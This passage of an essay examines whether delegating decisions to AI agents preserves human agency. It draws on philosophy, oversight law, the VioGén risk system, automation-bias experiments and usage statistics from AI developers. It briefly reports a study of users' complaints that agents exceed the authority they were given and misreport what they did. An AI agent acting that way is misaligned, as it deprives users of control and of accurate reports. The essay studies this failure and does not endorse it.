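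*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) tries to specify when reliance is warranted and when fluent prose has merely induced it. On its account, users need, among other things, grounds to inspect and contest a system's output or to withhold their trust. For professional work, this is a better standard than whether a user readily endorses the output. However, Ben could have inspected his message at any time before he approved it.

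### Who chose the arrangement

*Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Scherz and Green, 2025), a book by a research group convened under the Holy See's Centre for Digital Culture, starts from the person's own judgement. It defines responsible agency as voluntary action that a person freely chooses, informed by reason and aimed at human goods. The person deliberates, reaches a judgement and then acts on it. The book also distinguishes between freedom from interference and freedom to pursue what is good, and says the first is not enough. Nobody interfered with Ben, but he acted on a judgement he had not reached himself.

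This separates the two cases more cleanly than anything in Illich or Clark, but it depends on a demanding view of what freedom is for. The group holds that freedom is ultimately for right relationships with other people and with God. It expects readers outside the Christian tradition to recognise much of its account, and they can probably accept the requirement to reach one's own judgement without accepting the theology. They would still have to say how much deliberation is enough and when someone may rely on another's judgement. The group itself doubts that people want isolated freedom, and writes that they are often looking for a friend with whom to act.

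The book deals with losses of agency that others impose, such as a traveller's endless loop with an airline chatbot. It leaves voluntary losses for future work, so it does not apply its account to anyone like Ben. It does say that someone who lets an autonomous vehicle drive is using their agency to reduce it, for the sake of some other good, which is a harsher description than Bandura's "proxy agency".

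Cory Doctorow's main test is whether people choose to use a technology or have it imposed on them. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (Doctorow, 2025), he asks why some people find that AI makes their work miserable while others delight in it. He defines a centaur as a person whom a machine assists, and a reverse centaur as a person who has to serve as the machine's assistant. Doctorow was a centaur when he used Whisper, a transcription model on his own laptop, to find a podcast he wanted to quote but could not place. He transcribed 30 hours of audio, searched the text and checked the quotation against the recording. He chose how to use the AI and could ignore it when it was no use. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* gives two examples from his 2026 book on the subject. Doctorow can switch off the lane warning in his car, but an Amazon delivery driver must sign into at least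 nine apps and drive while AI continuously scores them.

Illich had already made much of this argument. He required that nobody be obliged to use a convivial tool, and he feared technology that turns people into accessories of machines. Doctorow added the idea of looking for the compulsion in the terms of the job, which explains how the same software can help one person and wear out another. If Ben worked for a care agency that gave him two minutes to approve each AI-written plan, he would be a reverse centaur no matter how carefully he read, though his employer could change that without altering the software.

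For people who delegate freely, though, the distinction mostly restates the question. Ana and Ben both chose to use an agent and could have stopped, so both are centaurs. Doctorow accepts this, writing that centaurs may make poor choices about AI but the choices are theirs, and he compares them to a cyclist who rides recklessly and crashes. One could say that Ben made himself the agent's assistant by approving whatever it proposed, but nobody forced him to. We could call him a reverse centaur only if we had already decided that the agent was in charge.

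Doctorow's test is most informative about people whose job is to check what AI produces. In 2025 a summer reading guide from the publisher Hearst recommended books that did not exist. The freelancer named on the list was almost the only author of the 64-page supplement it came from. When the journalist Jason Koebler compiled similar lists as an intern, he worked with two other interns, an experienced editor and a fact-checking department. Doctorow doesn't know whether anyone told the freelancer to use AI, but argues that nobody could have done so much work without it. He thinks the freelancer's real job was to be the "human in the loop", on a schedule that left him no time to do it well, and to take the blame for the AI's mistakes.

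## Is it enough that a human is present or overseeing?

The freelancer behind Hearst's reading guide was supposed to check it, but the guide was printed with invented books in it. One could say that no human was really present, because nobody had thought about what the pages said. On this view, delegation goes well when a person attends to the work and uses their own judgement, however capable the AI is. The view is attractive because it separates Ana, who was present in this sense, from Ben, who was not. It also resembles the reasoning behind laws that require people to oversee automated systems.

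### Presence in the work

*The Presence Problem* (Parker, 2026) presents the popular form of this idea. Tyler Parker wrote the essay with the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer people who dismiss any video or article made with AI's help. Parker agrees that AI has flooded the internet with worthless material, but blames "the human's absence" rather than the software. In Parker's view, a video maker who develops the ideas, records their own voice, makes the editing decisions and takes responsibility for the result is still the video's author, just as a lawyer who has AI research a case and draft a brief is still the lawyer.

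Parker tells readers to judge whether a work has a person in it by looking for a perspective that somebody is defending. That test may work for a bad script, but Ben's message probably defends a perspective quite well, and his sister can't tell from reading it that the perspective isn't his. Parker partly concedes the problem and worries about tools good enough to make a person's absence undetectable.

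*The Human-in-the-Loop Fallacy* also argues that a person can take part in a process without having authority over it. If AI provides the starting point, the options and the pace, the person who reviews its output is only doing quality control. Even if Ben had chosen carefully among three AI-written plans, he would have played no part in framing them. The essay goes too far in insisting that people must remain the "origin point", since people often discover what they want by reacting to someone else's suggestion. But it is right that Ben's attention would count for more if he could also reject all three plans and ask a different question.

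### Control without watching

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, offers a more exact account. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should keep control over lethal force without agreeing on what that involved. The paper sets two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, its outcomes must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

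Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system as it works. A driverless taxi could satisfy both while its passenger sleeps, if it responds to what matters on the road and someone at the company understands its limits and takes responsibility for them. Conversely, a soldier who fires whenever a light comes on is present at every shot, but the reasons against firing make no difference to what happens.

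The tracking condition suggests asking whether Ana's and Ben's messages would have been different if their reasons had been different. If Ana had been able to look after her mother for three days a week instead of one, she would have told the agent and the letter would have changed. Ben gave the agent no view of his own, so his reasons could have affected what it wrote only through his description of the situation.

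However, in the theory, designers' reasons count as well as users'. If the developer built Ben's agent to propose considerate plans, and it proposed one, the message tracked the developer's reasons. The message could then be under meaningful human control without being under Ben's control. That is acceptable for weapons and cars, where the public mainly needs somebody to be in control and answer for the outcome. But Ben's agency depends on whether his own reasons had an effect.

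### What people do with wrong answers

People who can overrule an AI don't necessarily do it when they should. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments that measured how often they do. Participants had an AI assistant and answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

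Participants with AI access could choose whether to consult a chatbot built into the survey, and they typed in their own final answers. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

The first experiment had 359 participants, 121 of whom had no access to AI. Those with access consulted the chatbot on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its faulty ones, so they overruled about one faulty answer in five. People without AI answered 45.8 per cent of questions correctly. People with access scored 71.0 per cent on questions where the chatbot was set to answer correctly and 31.5 per cent where it was set to answer wrongly.

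The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how gullible people were. People often reach the same faulty answers by themselves, so some participants would have made the same mistake without the assistant. Participants also had no particular reason to expect the assistant to be wrong half the time. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a fairer measure of the harm, and it is still large, especially since it includes questions on which people never opened the chat.

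In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. They did worse overall but showed no clear sign of being less able to tell good advice from bad. They followed 72.3 per cent of faulty answers, compared with 74.6 per cent among people with unlimited time.

In the third experiment, with 450 participants, the researchers tried to make people more careful. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. Everyone also answered one question without AI.

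| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled faulty advice after consulting the AI | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed correct advice after consulting the AI | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy on the question without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The careful group also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of AI. But Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so we can't tell from their experiment how much each contributed. Feedback may explain much of the effect, because it showed participants how unreliable this assistant was.

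A defender of presence can reasonably reply that participants who accepted wrong answers without question were not present in the required sense, because they did not use their judgement. But on that view, giving someone the power to overrule an AI does not make them present. It is also harder to say that the careful group did not use their judgement. They were evidently trying, since they did much better than the others when they worked alone, yet they still followed more than half of the faulty answers they asked for.

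### Spain's VioGén system

The stakes are higher in Spain's VioGén system than in laboratory puzzles. Police use it to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner is likely to suffer it again. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) describes how an officer marks 35 indicators on a form as present or absent. The system adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme", which determines how much police protection the woman gets. Officers may raise the risk level but not lower it.

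The best-known figure about VioGén is that officers keep the score it gives them in 95 per cent of cases. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) attributes the figure to an external audit. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) credits Eticas, but Eticas did not measure it and cites a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also traces it to a 2014 study. So these sources are not independent evidence for the figure, which predates both the 2019 version of the form and a larger reform in 2025.

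Eticas infers that officers are "delegating their agency onto the system". Sanz Gallardo describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. The score gives officers a first impression that influences how they interpret the woman's account. A label such as "low risk" also looks more precise than an officer's hunch, and it is already linked to a set of police measures. Officers who are short of time have good reason to accept the label. Eticas cites observations that they relied on the score more when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload.

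By Sanz Gallardo's account, at least 55 women were murdered after being rated at low or negligible risk. One was Lobna Hemid, in 2022. These deaths alone don't show how often an officer knew something that should have led them to raise the score. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the government had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm, so they have had little chance to find out.

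The 95 per cent figure could overstate or understate how much officers think for themselves. An officer who found a score too high had no way to lower it, so some officers recorded as agreeing may have disagreed. But officers also use their judgement before the score exists, when they decide which indicators are present. An officer who takes a threat seriously can mark it on the form, and may then have no reason to change the result.

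The 2025 reform, VioGén 2, is meant to bring in more of that judgement. It abolished the "no risk" category and made officers collect information about the woman's circumstances that the old form could miss. Whether officers now depart from the score in the right cases matters more than whether they do so more often.

### What an agreement rate hides

For example, suppose Carla and Dev each review 1,000 decisions by an AI system and never overrule a correct one. Carla's system makes 50 errors, and she catches 20 per cent of them. Dev's makes 10, and he catches 80 per cent.

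| | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 10 | 8 |
| Errors the reviewer lets through | 40 | 2 |
| Decisions where the reviewer agrees with the AI | 990 (99.0%) | 992 (99.2%) |

Dev is by far the better reviewer, yet he agrees with his system slightly more often than Carla agrees with hers. When reviewers never overrule a correct decision,

agreement rate = 1 − (AI's error rate × reviewer's catch rate)

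A high agreement rate can therefore come from a good system with a careful reviewer, or from a worse system with a careless one. Even VioGén's 95 per cent could come from either, if we ignore the ban on lowering scores. Officers would agree with the system 95 per cent of the time if it was wrong in 5 per cent of cases and they corrected every mistake, or if it was wrong in 25 per cent of cases and they corrected only a fifth of the mistakes. The rates at which people approve or interrupt coding agents' actions are ambiguous in the same way.

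To tell Carla from Dev, their employer needs to know which decisions were wrong, and one way is to plant some errors. EDPS describes how airports already do this with X-ray screeners. Software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments, then tells the screeners whether they spotted them. EDPS recommends similar checks for people who oversee automated decisions. Shaw and Nave's faulty answers work on the same principle. But planted errors reveal little about whether someone would catch real ones that look different, and whoever plants them must already know the right answer. The method therefore suits miscalculated benefits better than questions like Ben's.

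### Oversight as a legal requirement

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Under *Article 14*, the company that provides such a system must enable the people overseeing it to understand what it can and can't do, to monitor it and to notice when it isn't working properly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it. The article specifically requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

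No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed it. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* confirms the 2027 date. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities' systems are treated separately.

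Once it applies, Article 14 will require more than a person who clicks "approve", but it mostly covers what providers must make possible. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Shaw and Nave's third experiment supports the point about context, because the changes that helped were pay and feedback, which an employer controls and a software provider usually doesn't. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but how much this achieves will depend on what those organisations reward.

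A human's presence does not ensure effective oversight. EDPS gives two cases in which overseers officially had the power to intervene. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups for different levels of support. Advisers could override the result, but they had too much work and too little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated repayment demands to welfare recipients. Many processed the demands without a proper review because their targets rewarded the number they issued. EDPS concludes, following work by Sterz and colleagues, that overseers need a means of intervening, relevant information, real authority to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role.

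Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things the evidence suggests they mostly can't do. He argues that such policies can also cause harm, because the promise of human oversight makes faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for failures to front-line staff. Before an agency deploys an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit both to democratic review.

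Carla still corrects ten errors, so dismissing her would make matters worse if the agency is going to use the system anyway. But if the agency got permission to use it only because Carla would be checking, the relevant comparison is between the 40 errors that get past her and the number the agency made before it bought the system. If its staff used to make 30 errors in 1,000 decisions, the promise of her oversight has led to ten more.

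Green's argument is strongest against rules that only require a human in the process. It is weaker against a rule that requires an agency to measure how many errors its overseers catch, and his own proposal includes such evidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would presumably agree with him about blame. The agency can trace a bad decision to Carla through the log, but that doesn't satisfy their tracing condition unless she understood what the system could do.

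### Can capability be set aside?

According to the presence proposal, whether delegation erodes human agency doesn't depend on the AI's abilities. VioGén gives this some support, because officers apparently deferred to a weighted questionnaire far simpler than any modern AI model. Ana, meanwhile, could use the most capable agent in the world and still decide for herself.

Capability matters more when a person does pay attention and has to judge what they see. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which EDPS quotes at length, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers install an automatic controller because it does a job better than the human operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She called this task impossible because the operator can't follow the controller's decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

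People can sometimes oversee an AI far more capable than they are, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people could work out by hand which two large primes multiply to give a particular number, but anyone with a calculator can check a proposed pair. The bat-and-ball answer also takes only a few seconds to check. On tasks like these, mistakes get through mainly because nobody checks.

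Other tasks require nearly as much skill to check as to do. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Explanations don't reliably help. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong advice about antidepressants led to worse choices when it came with a simple, limited explanation. So even expert overseers are vulnerable, though expertise may help them. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow faulty advice. Overseers also have to maintain their competence, which is one reason to require, as Mateescu does, that good delegation preserve people's capacities.

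Agents are even harder to oversee, because they take many steps and then report on their own work. *Babysitting AI Agents* collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated from January 2025 to June 2026. It sorted the failures users described into 23 categories, such as exceeding the authority the user had given, misreporting what the agent had done, and running without making progress. One user complained that watching an agent's every action took several times longer than doing the job alone. The researchers then showed failure scenarios to 73 experienced users, who considered the more severe failures harder to notice. People who had already experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than people who hadn't. The study didn't test whether users would catch the failures, but if their opinions are right, someone overseeing an agent may spend hours on small mistakes and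 miss the worst ones.

A more capable system can also make a weak overseer matter less. If Dev's vigilance slipped until he caught only 20 per cent of his system's 10 errors, he would let 8 through. If Carla improved until she caught 80 per cent of her system's 50 errors, she would still let 10 through. An applicant who just wants a correct decision would be slightly better off with Dev, even though he is less vigilant. Such slips are likely because, as EDPS notes, people become less vigilant when errors are rare. Human oversight could therefore get worse as AI improves, even though the results get better.

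That would be welcome for benefit calculations, where the right answer doesn't depend on what the reviewer values. Ben's decision is different, because whether a plan is right for him depends partly on whether he could endorse it after thinking it over. A better AI might predict his conclusion, but it couldn't do the thinking for him. Yet being present wouldn't make him competent to judge every part of the question. Whether his mother can safely live alone is largely a medical matter, and Ben could put her in danger by overruling good advice on it, even if he paid close attention to the plan.

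## What do measures of AI use and autonomy measure?

Ben's sister can't tell from his message who decided what it proposes. AI companies have much more evidence, because they hold records of millions of sessions that show how long an agent worked, what it did and when its user stepped in. Most published figures on delegation to AI come from such records. Each figure measures something definite, but people often cite it to prove something else.

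### Turns and tool calls

For its February 2026 study of agents, Anthropic used data from Claude Code, its coding agent, and from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. It could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. Anthropic has no reliable way to group API requests into sessions, so it analysed a random sample of 998,481 API tool calls individually.

In Claude Code, a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but Anthropic paid more attention to the longest turns. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The growth didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and ambition contributed, along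 with improvements to the product.

A long turn shows that an agent worked for a long time without stopping, but not that the user had stopped watching. A faster model would also shorten the turn even if the user delegated just as much. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for AI autonomy, and it is a worse one for human agency. Someone who tells an agent to rename 10,000 photographs by date and place may start a very long turn after deciding everything they care about, whereas Ben's agent could have finished in under a minute.

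Counting tool calls has a similar limit, because a single call can carry out a decision of any size. The count also depends on what qualifies. The Indian Express describes a study of hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, between July and October 2025. The researchers counted an interaction as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application. Of the agentic queries, 55 per cent were personal, 30 per cent professional and 16 per cent educational.

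Suppose Ben had asked a chatbot what should happen to his mother, then typed its answer to his sister himself. The Comet definition would not count this as delegating to an agent, but it would count having the browser change an account setting. The newspaper also points out that Comet's users were early adopters, and that a record of what they delegated can't show why they were comfortable delegating it or what they refused to hand over.

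### Do experienced users supervise less, or differently?

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Users can switch on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, and they can interrupt it while it works. Anthropic found that people with more experience did both more often:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
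| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic reads this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. That is plausible, especially for software, because a programmer can run the finished code and see whether it works. People also lose little by giving up approval clicks if they were making them as carelessly as Ben made his.

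But several other things could produce the same numbers. Anthropic itself notes that everyone starts with manual approval by default, so some of the rise may come from people finding the setting they would have preferred from the beginning. People could also switch off the prompts because they find them tedious, without trusting the agent any more than before.

The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. The comparison may partly be between occasional and very heavy users, who might have differed from the start.

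Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, a possibility Anthropic raises. Like Carla's and Dev's agreement rates, an interruption rate depends on both how often the AI goes wrong and how often the person catches it, so it can rise even as the person's supervision gets worse. If a new user's agent goes wrong in 10 per cent of turns and the user stops half of those, the interruption rate is 5 per cent, and the other 5 per cent of turns go wrong unchecked. If an experienced user's agent goes wrong in 30 per cent of turns and the user stops three-tenths of those, the interruption rate is 9 per cent, but 21 per cent of turns go wrong unchecked. The error and catch rates in this example are invented, but the resulting interruption rates match the published ones.

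Whether 9 per cent is a lot also depends on whether interruptions are counted by turn or by session. Experienced users leave about nine turns in ten alone, and The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that they "don't intervene much more often". But Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found about four turns in a typical session. If each turn had the same independent chance of an interruption, 31 per cent of four-turn sessions would contain at least one at the 9 per cent rate, compared with 19 per cent at the lower rate.

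Counting interruptions per action could reverse the trend. In the same study, each prompt set off about five actions for users rated as novices and about 12 for those rated as experts. If new and experienced users differed in the same way, which is only a guess, interruptions would have fallen from 1 per 100 actions among new users to 0.75 among experienced ones.

Not every interruption is an act of oversight either. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons people interrupted, the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), but in 17 per cent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7 per cent, people wanted to take the next step themselves, which is a good sign of agency but has little to do with catching mistakes.

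Interventions by Anthropic's own staff moved in the opposite direction, falling from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic finds this encouraging too. It may well be right in both cases, but then the number of interventions can be good news whether it rises or falls, and the staff figures are persuasive because of the success rate.

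The agent can also return decisions to its user. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 per cent of the cases where it stopped itself, it was offering a choice between approaches. Anthropic warns that it may be stopping at the wrong moments. Still, an agent that had asked Ben how often he could visit his mother would have helped him form part of a view he did not yet have.

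In the API sample, 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that people find it impractical to approve each step of a long task, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

Both percentages probably overstate direct human involvement. Claude did the classifying, and when the researchers checked its work, it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement when there was none. On the other hand, Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review the work later. Ben's unread approval would count as involvement in either case.

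### What an agent could do if people let it

Anthropic also compares its turn lengths with an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The extreme turns in Claude Code lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic says the two numbers are not directly comparable but takes them as evidence of a "deployment overhang", meaning that people give models less latitude than the models could handle.

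The five-hour estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses estimates. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person:

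P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is h, since the formula gives one half when t equals h.

A five-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so these two numbers alone don't show an overhang.

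The measure also becomes less reliable as models improve. In January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By May, it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction and reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

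A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

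*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's latest update, released on 20 November 2026, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI designed for them were useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

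Results from real workplaces vary just as much by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working alone, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that the tasks AI manages in real work are much shorter than people have projected from METR's chart.

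This matters to someone deciding whether an agent can do a job, since delegating to an incompetent agent rarely serves anyone's aims. But Ana and Ben could use the same agent, with the same horizon, so capability can't explain the difference between them. The term "overhang" also implies that any latitude people withhold is wasted. That may be true of debugging, but someone who could let an AI decide about their mother's care may want to make that decision themselves.

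### Scoring the delegation itself

Anthropic measures delegation more directly in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It has Claude sort conversations into five types. Two count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user hands over a task and comments on the results. The other three types count as augmentation: learning about a topic, working through a task together (task iteration) and asking for feedback on one's own work (validation).

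Anthropic (2026) classed 52 per cent of November 2025 conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer product, as augmentation and 45 per cent as automation. Three months earlier, automation had been more common. The share of directive conversations rose from 27 per cent in January 2025 to 39 per cent in August, then fell to 32 per cent in November. Anthropic suggests that new product features may have encouraged more collaboration. It had also changed the model that classifies the conversations, though it says such changes tend to have modest effects.

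These categories describe how a user and Claude interact, so they can miss how much Claude decides. Anthropic's example is "Translate this paragraph into French", which is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. The January report therefore added a score from 1 to 5 for AI autonomy, meaning how far the user leaves decisions to Claude. To check this and other new measures, the researchers compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They wanted the scores to be directionally accurate, and they warn against treating any score as exact.

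The autonomy score comes closer to measuring human agency than any measure based on time or clicks, but it doesn't weight decisions by how much they matter to the person. In the January report, requests for help with software and with personal life both averaged around 3.5. Letting Claude choose how to structure a program can get the same score as letting it choose how to handle a family quarrel, though most people would mind losing the second choice far more.

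In June 2026, Anthropic compared the score across its products. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, it was higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, an agent for office work. The average gap was 0.37 points, and about two-thirds of it came from people delegating more on the same tasks. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Model choice explained only part of the gap, since sessions using Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models still differed by 0.26 points.

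The product evidently changes how people work a great deal, or attracts people who already work differently. But 13 rounds don't necessarily involve 13 times as much thought as one. Someone can write "make it punchier" a dozen times without deciding anything about the argument. A single prompt can also contain a page of considered instructions, and Ana did something like this when she explained to the agent what she wanted.

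The reports also differ on how experience affects the way people use AI. Anthropic (2026) used data from February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for Claude.ai at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were more likely to iterate with Claude and much less likely to give it directives, which Anthropic says counts against its earlier hypothesis that experienced users automate more. Their conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or 3 points when compared on the same kinds of task. The sample excluded people who had tried Claude and given up, so those who stayed may have been better suited to it from the start.

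More experienced users auto-approve more in a coding agent and go back and forth more with a chatbot. Both trends could reflect people learning what suits each product, and neither shows that experienced users delegate more in general.

The expertise study separates planning decisions (what to do and what counts as finished) from execution decisions (which files to change and what code to write). On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. Claude took about eight actions per turn where users made over 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions. A high number of actions per turn can therefore indicate that the user has let Claude decide what to do as well as how to do it.

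The same number also rises with the user's knowledge. Experts' prompts set off more than twice as many actions as novices', and the difference persisted when the researchers controlled for the type and value of the work. Experts' sessions were also more likely to succeed. Claude rated expertise partly by how precisely people framed their directions, so some of the link may be built into the measure. Still, people who know what they want can plausibly say it once and leave the agent to work. A long chain of actions may therefore follow from many decisions by the user or from almost none.

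### What heavy delegators report

Anthropic's June report also surveyed users about their experience and linked answers from about 9,700 people to a random sample of up to 20 of each person's sessions between mid-May and early June. It left out anyone with fewer than five sessions. It then calculated each person's automation share, the proportion of their sampled sessions that were directive or feedback loops.

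Sixty-eight per cent said they learned more with AI, and 57 per cent said it had made their skills more valuable. People with a high automation share were about as likely as everyone else to say they learned more, and more likely to say their skills had gained value. They also expected AI to do more for their pay, job security and sense of meaning at work over the next year. If delegation were making people feel less capable, we would expect some sign of it in these answers.

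The respondents were far from typical workers. About 30 per cent had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of US employment, and only 12 per cent were women. But the main problem is that people choose how much to delegate, and a more representative sample of Claude users would not remove it. Suppose 100 people start delegating heavily, and 30 of them notice that they have stopped learning and cut back. A survey taken afterwards would find 70 contented heavy delegators. The other 30 would appear as light delegators, or not at all if they had stopped using Claude.

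Enthusiasm could also cause both the delegation and the positive answers. Anthropic can't rule this out, though its estimates hardly changed when it adjusted for how long people had used Claude. That adjustment wouldn't correct for the 30 who cut back, because they could have signed up on the same day as the other 70.

The answers are hard to interpret. Someone who is learning to direct agents and forgetting how to write code can truthfully say that they are learning more. They may also be right that their skills are worth more, since employers might pay well for directing agents. Neither answer measures how well they would do without the AI, and Anthropic accepts that its data do not rule out skill erosion. Rhonda kept her sense of her own potential after a chatbot failed the night before her investor meeting, and she would probably have given the survey two encouraging answers.

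### Ana and Ben on every measure

The entries for autonomy and planning are estimates of what a careful classifier would conclude from the two prompts.

| Measure | Ana | Ben | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn length | Under a minute | Under a minute | No |
| Tool calls | 1 | 1 | No |
| Full auto-approval | Off | Off | No |
| Interruptions | 0 | 0 | No |
| Human involvement in the tool call | Yes | Yes | No |
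| Type of conversation | Directive (automation) | Directive (automation) | No |
| Agent's time horizon | Same agent | Same agent | No |
| Says AI helps them learn | Could say yes | Could say yes | No |
| AI autonomy, 1 to 5 | About 2 | About 4 | Yes |
| User's share of planning decisions | Most | Few | Yes |

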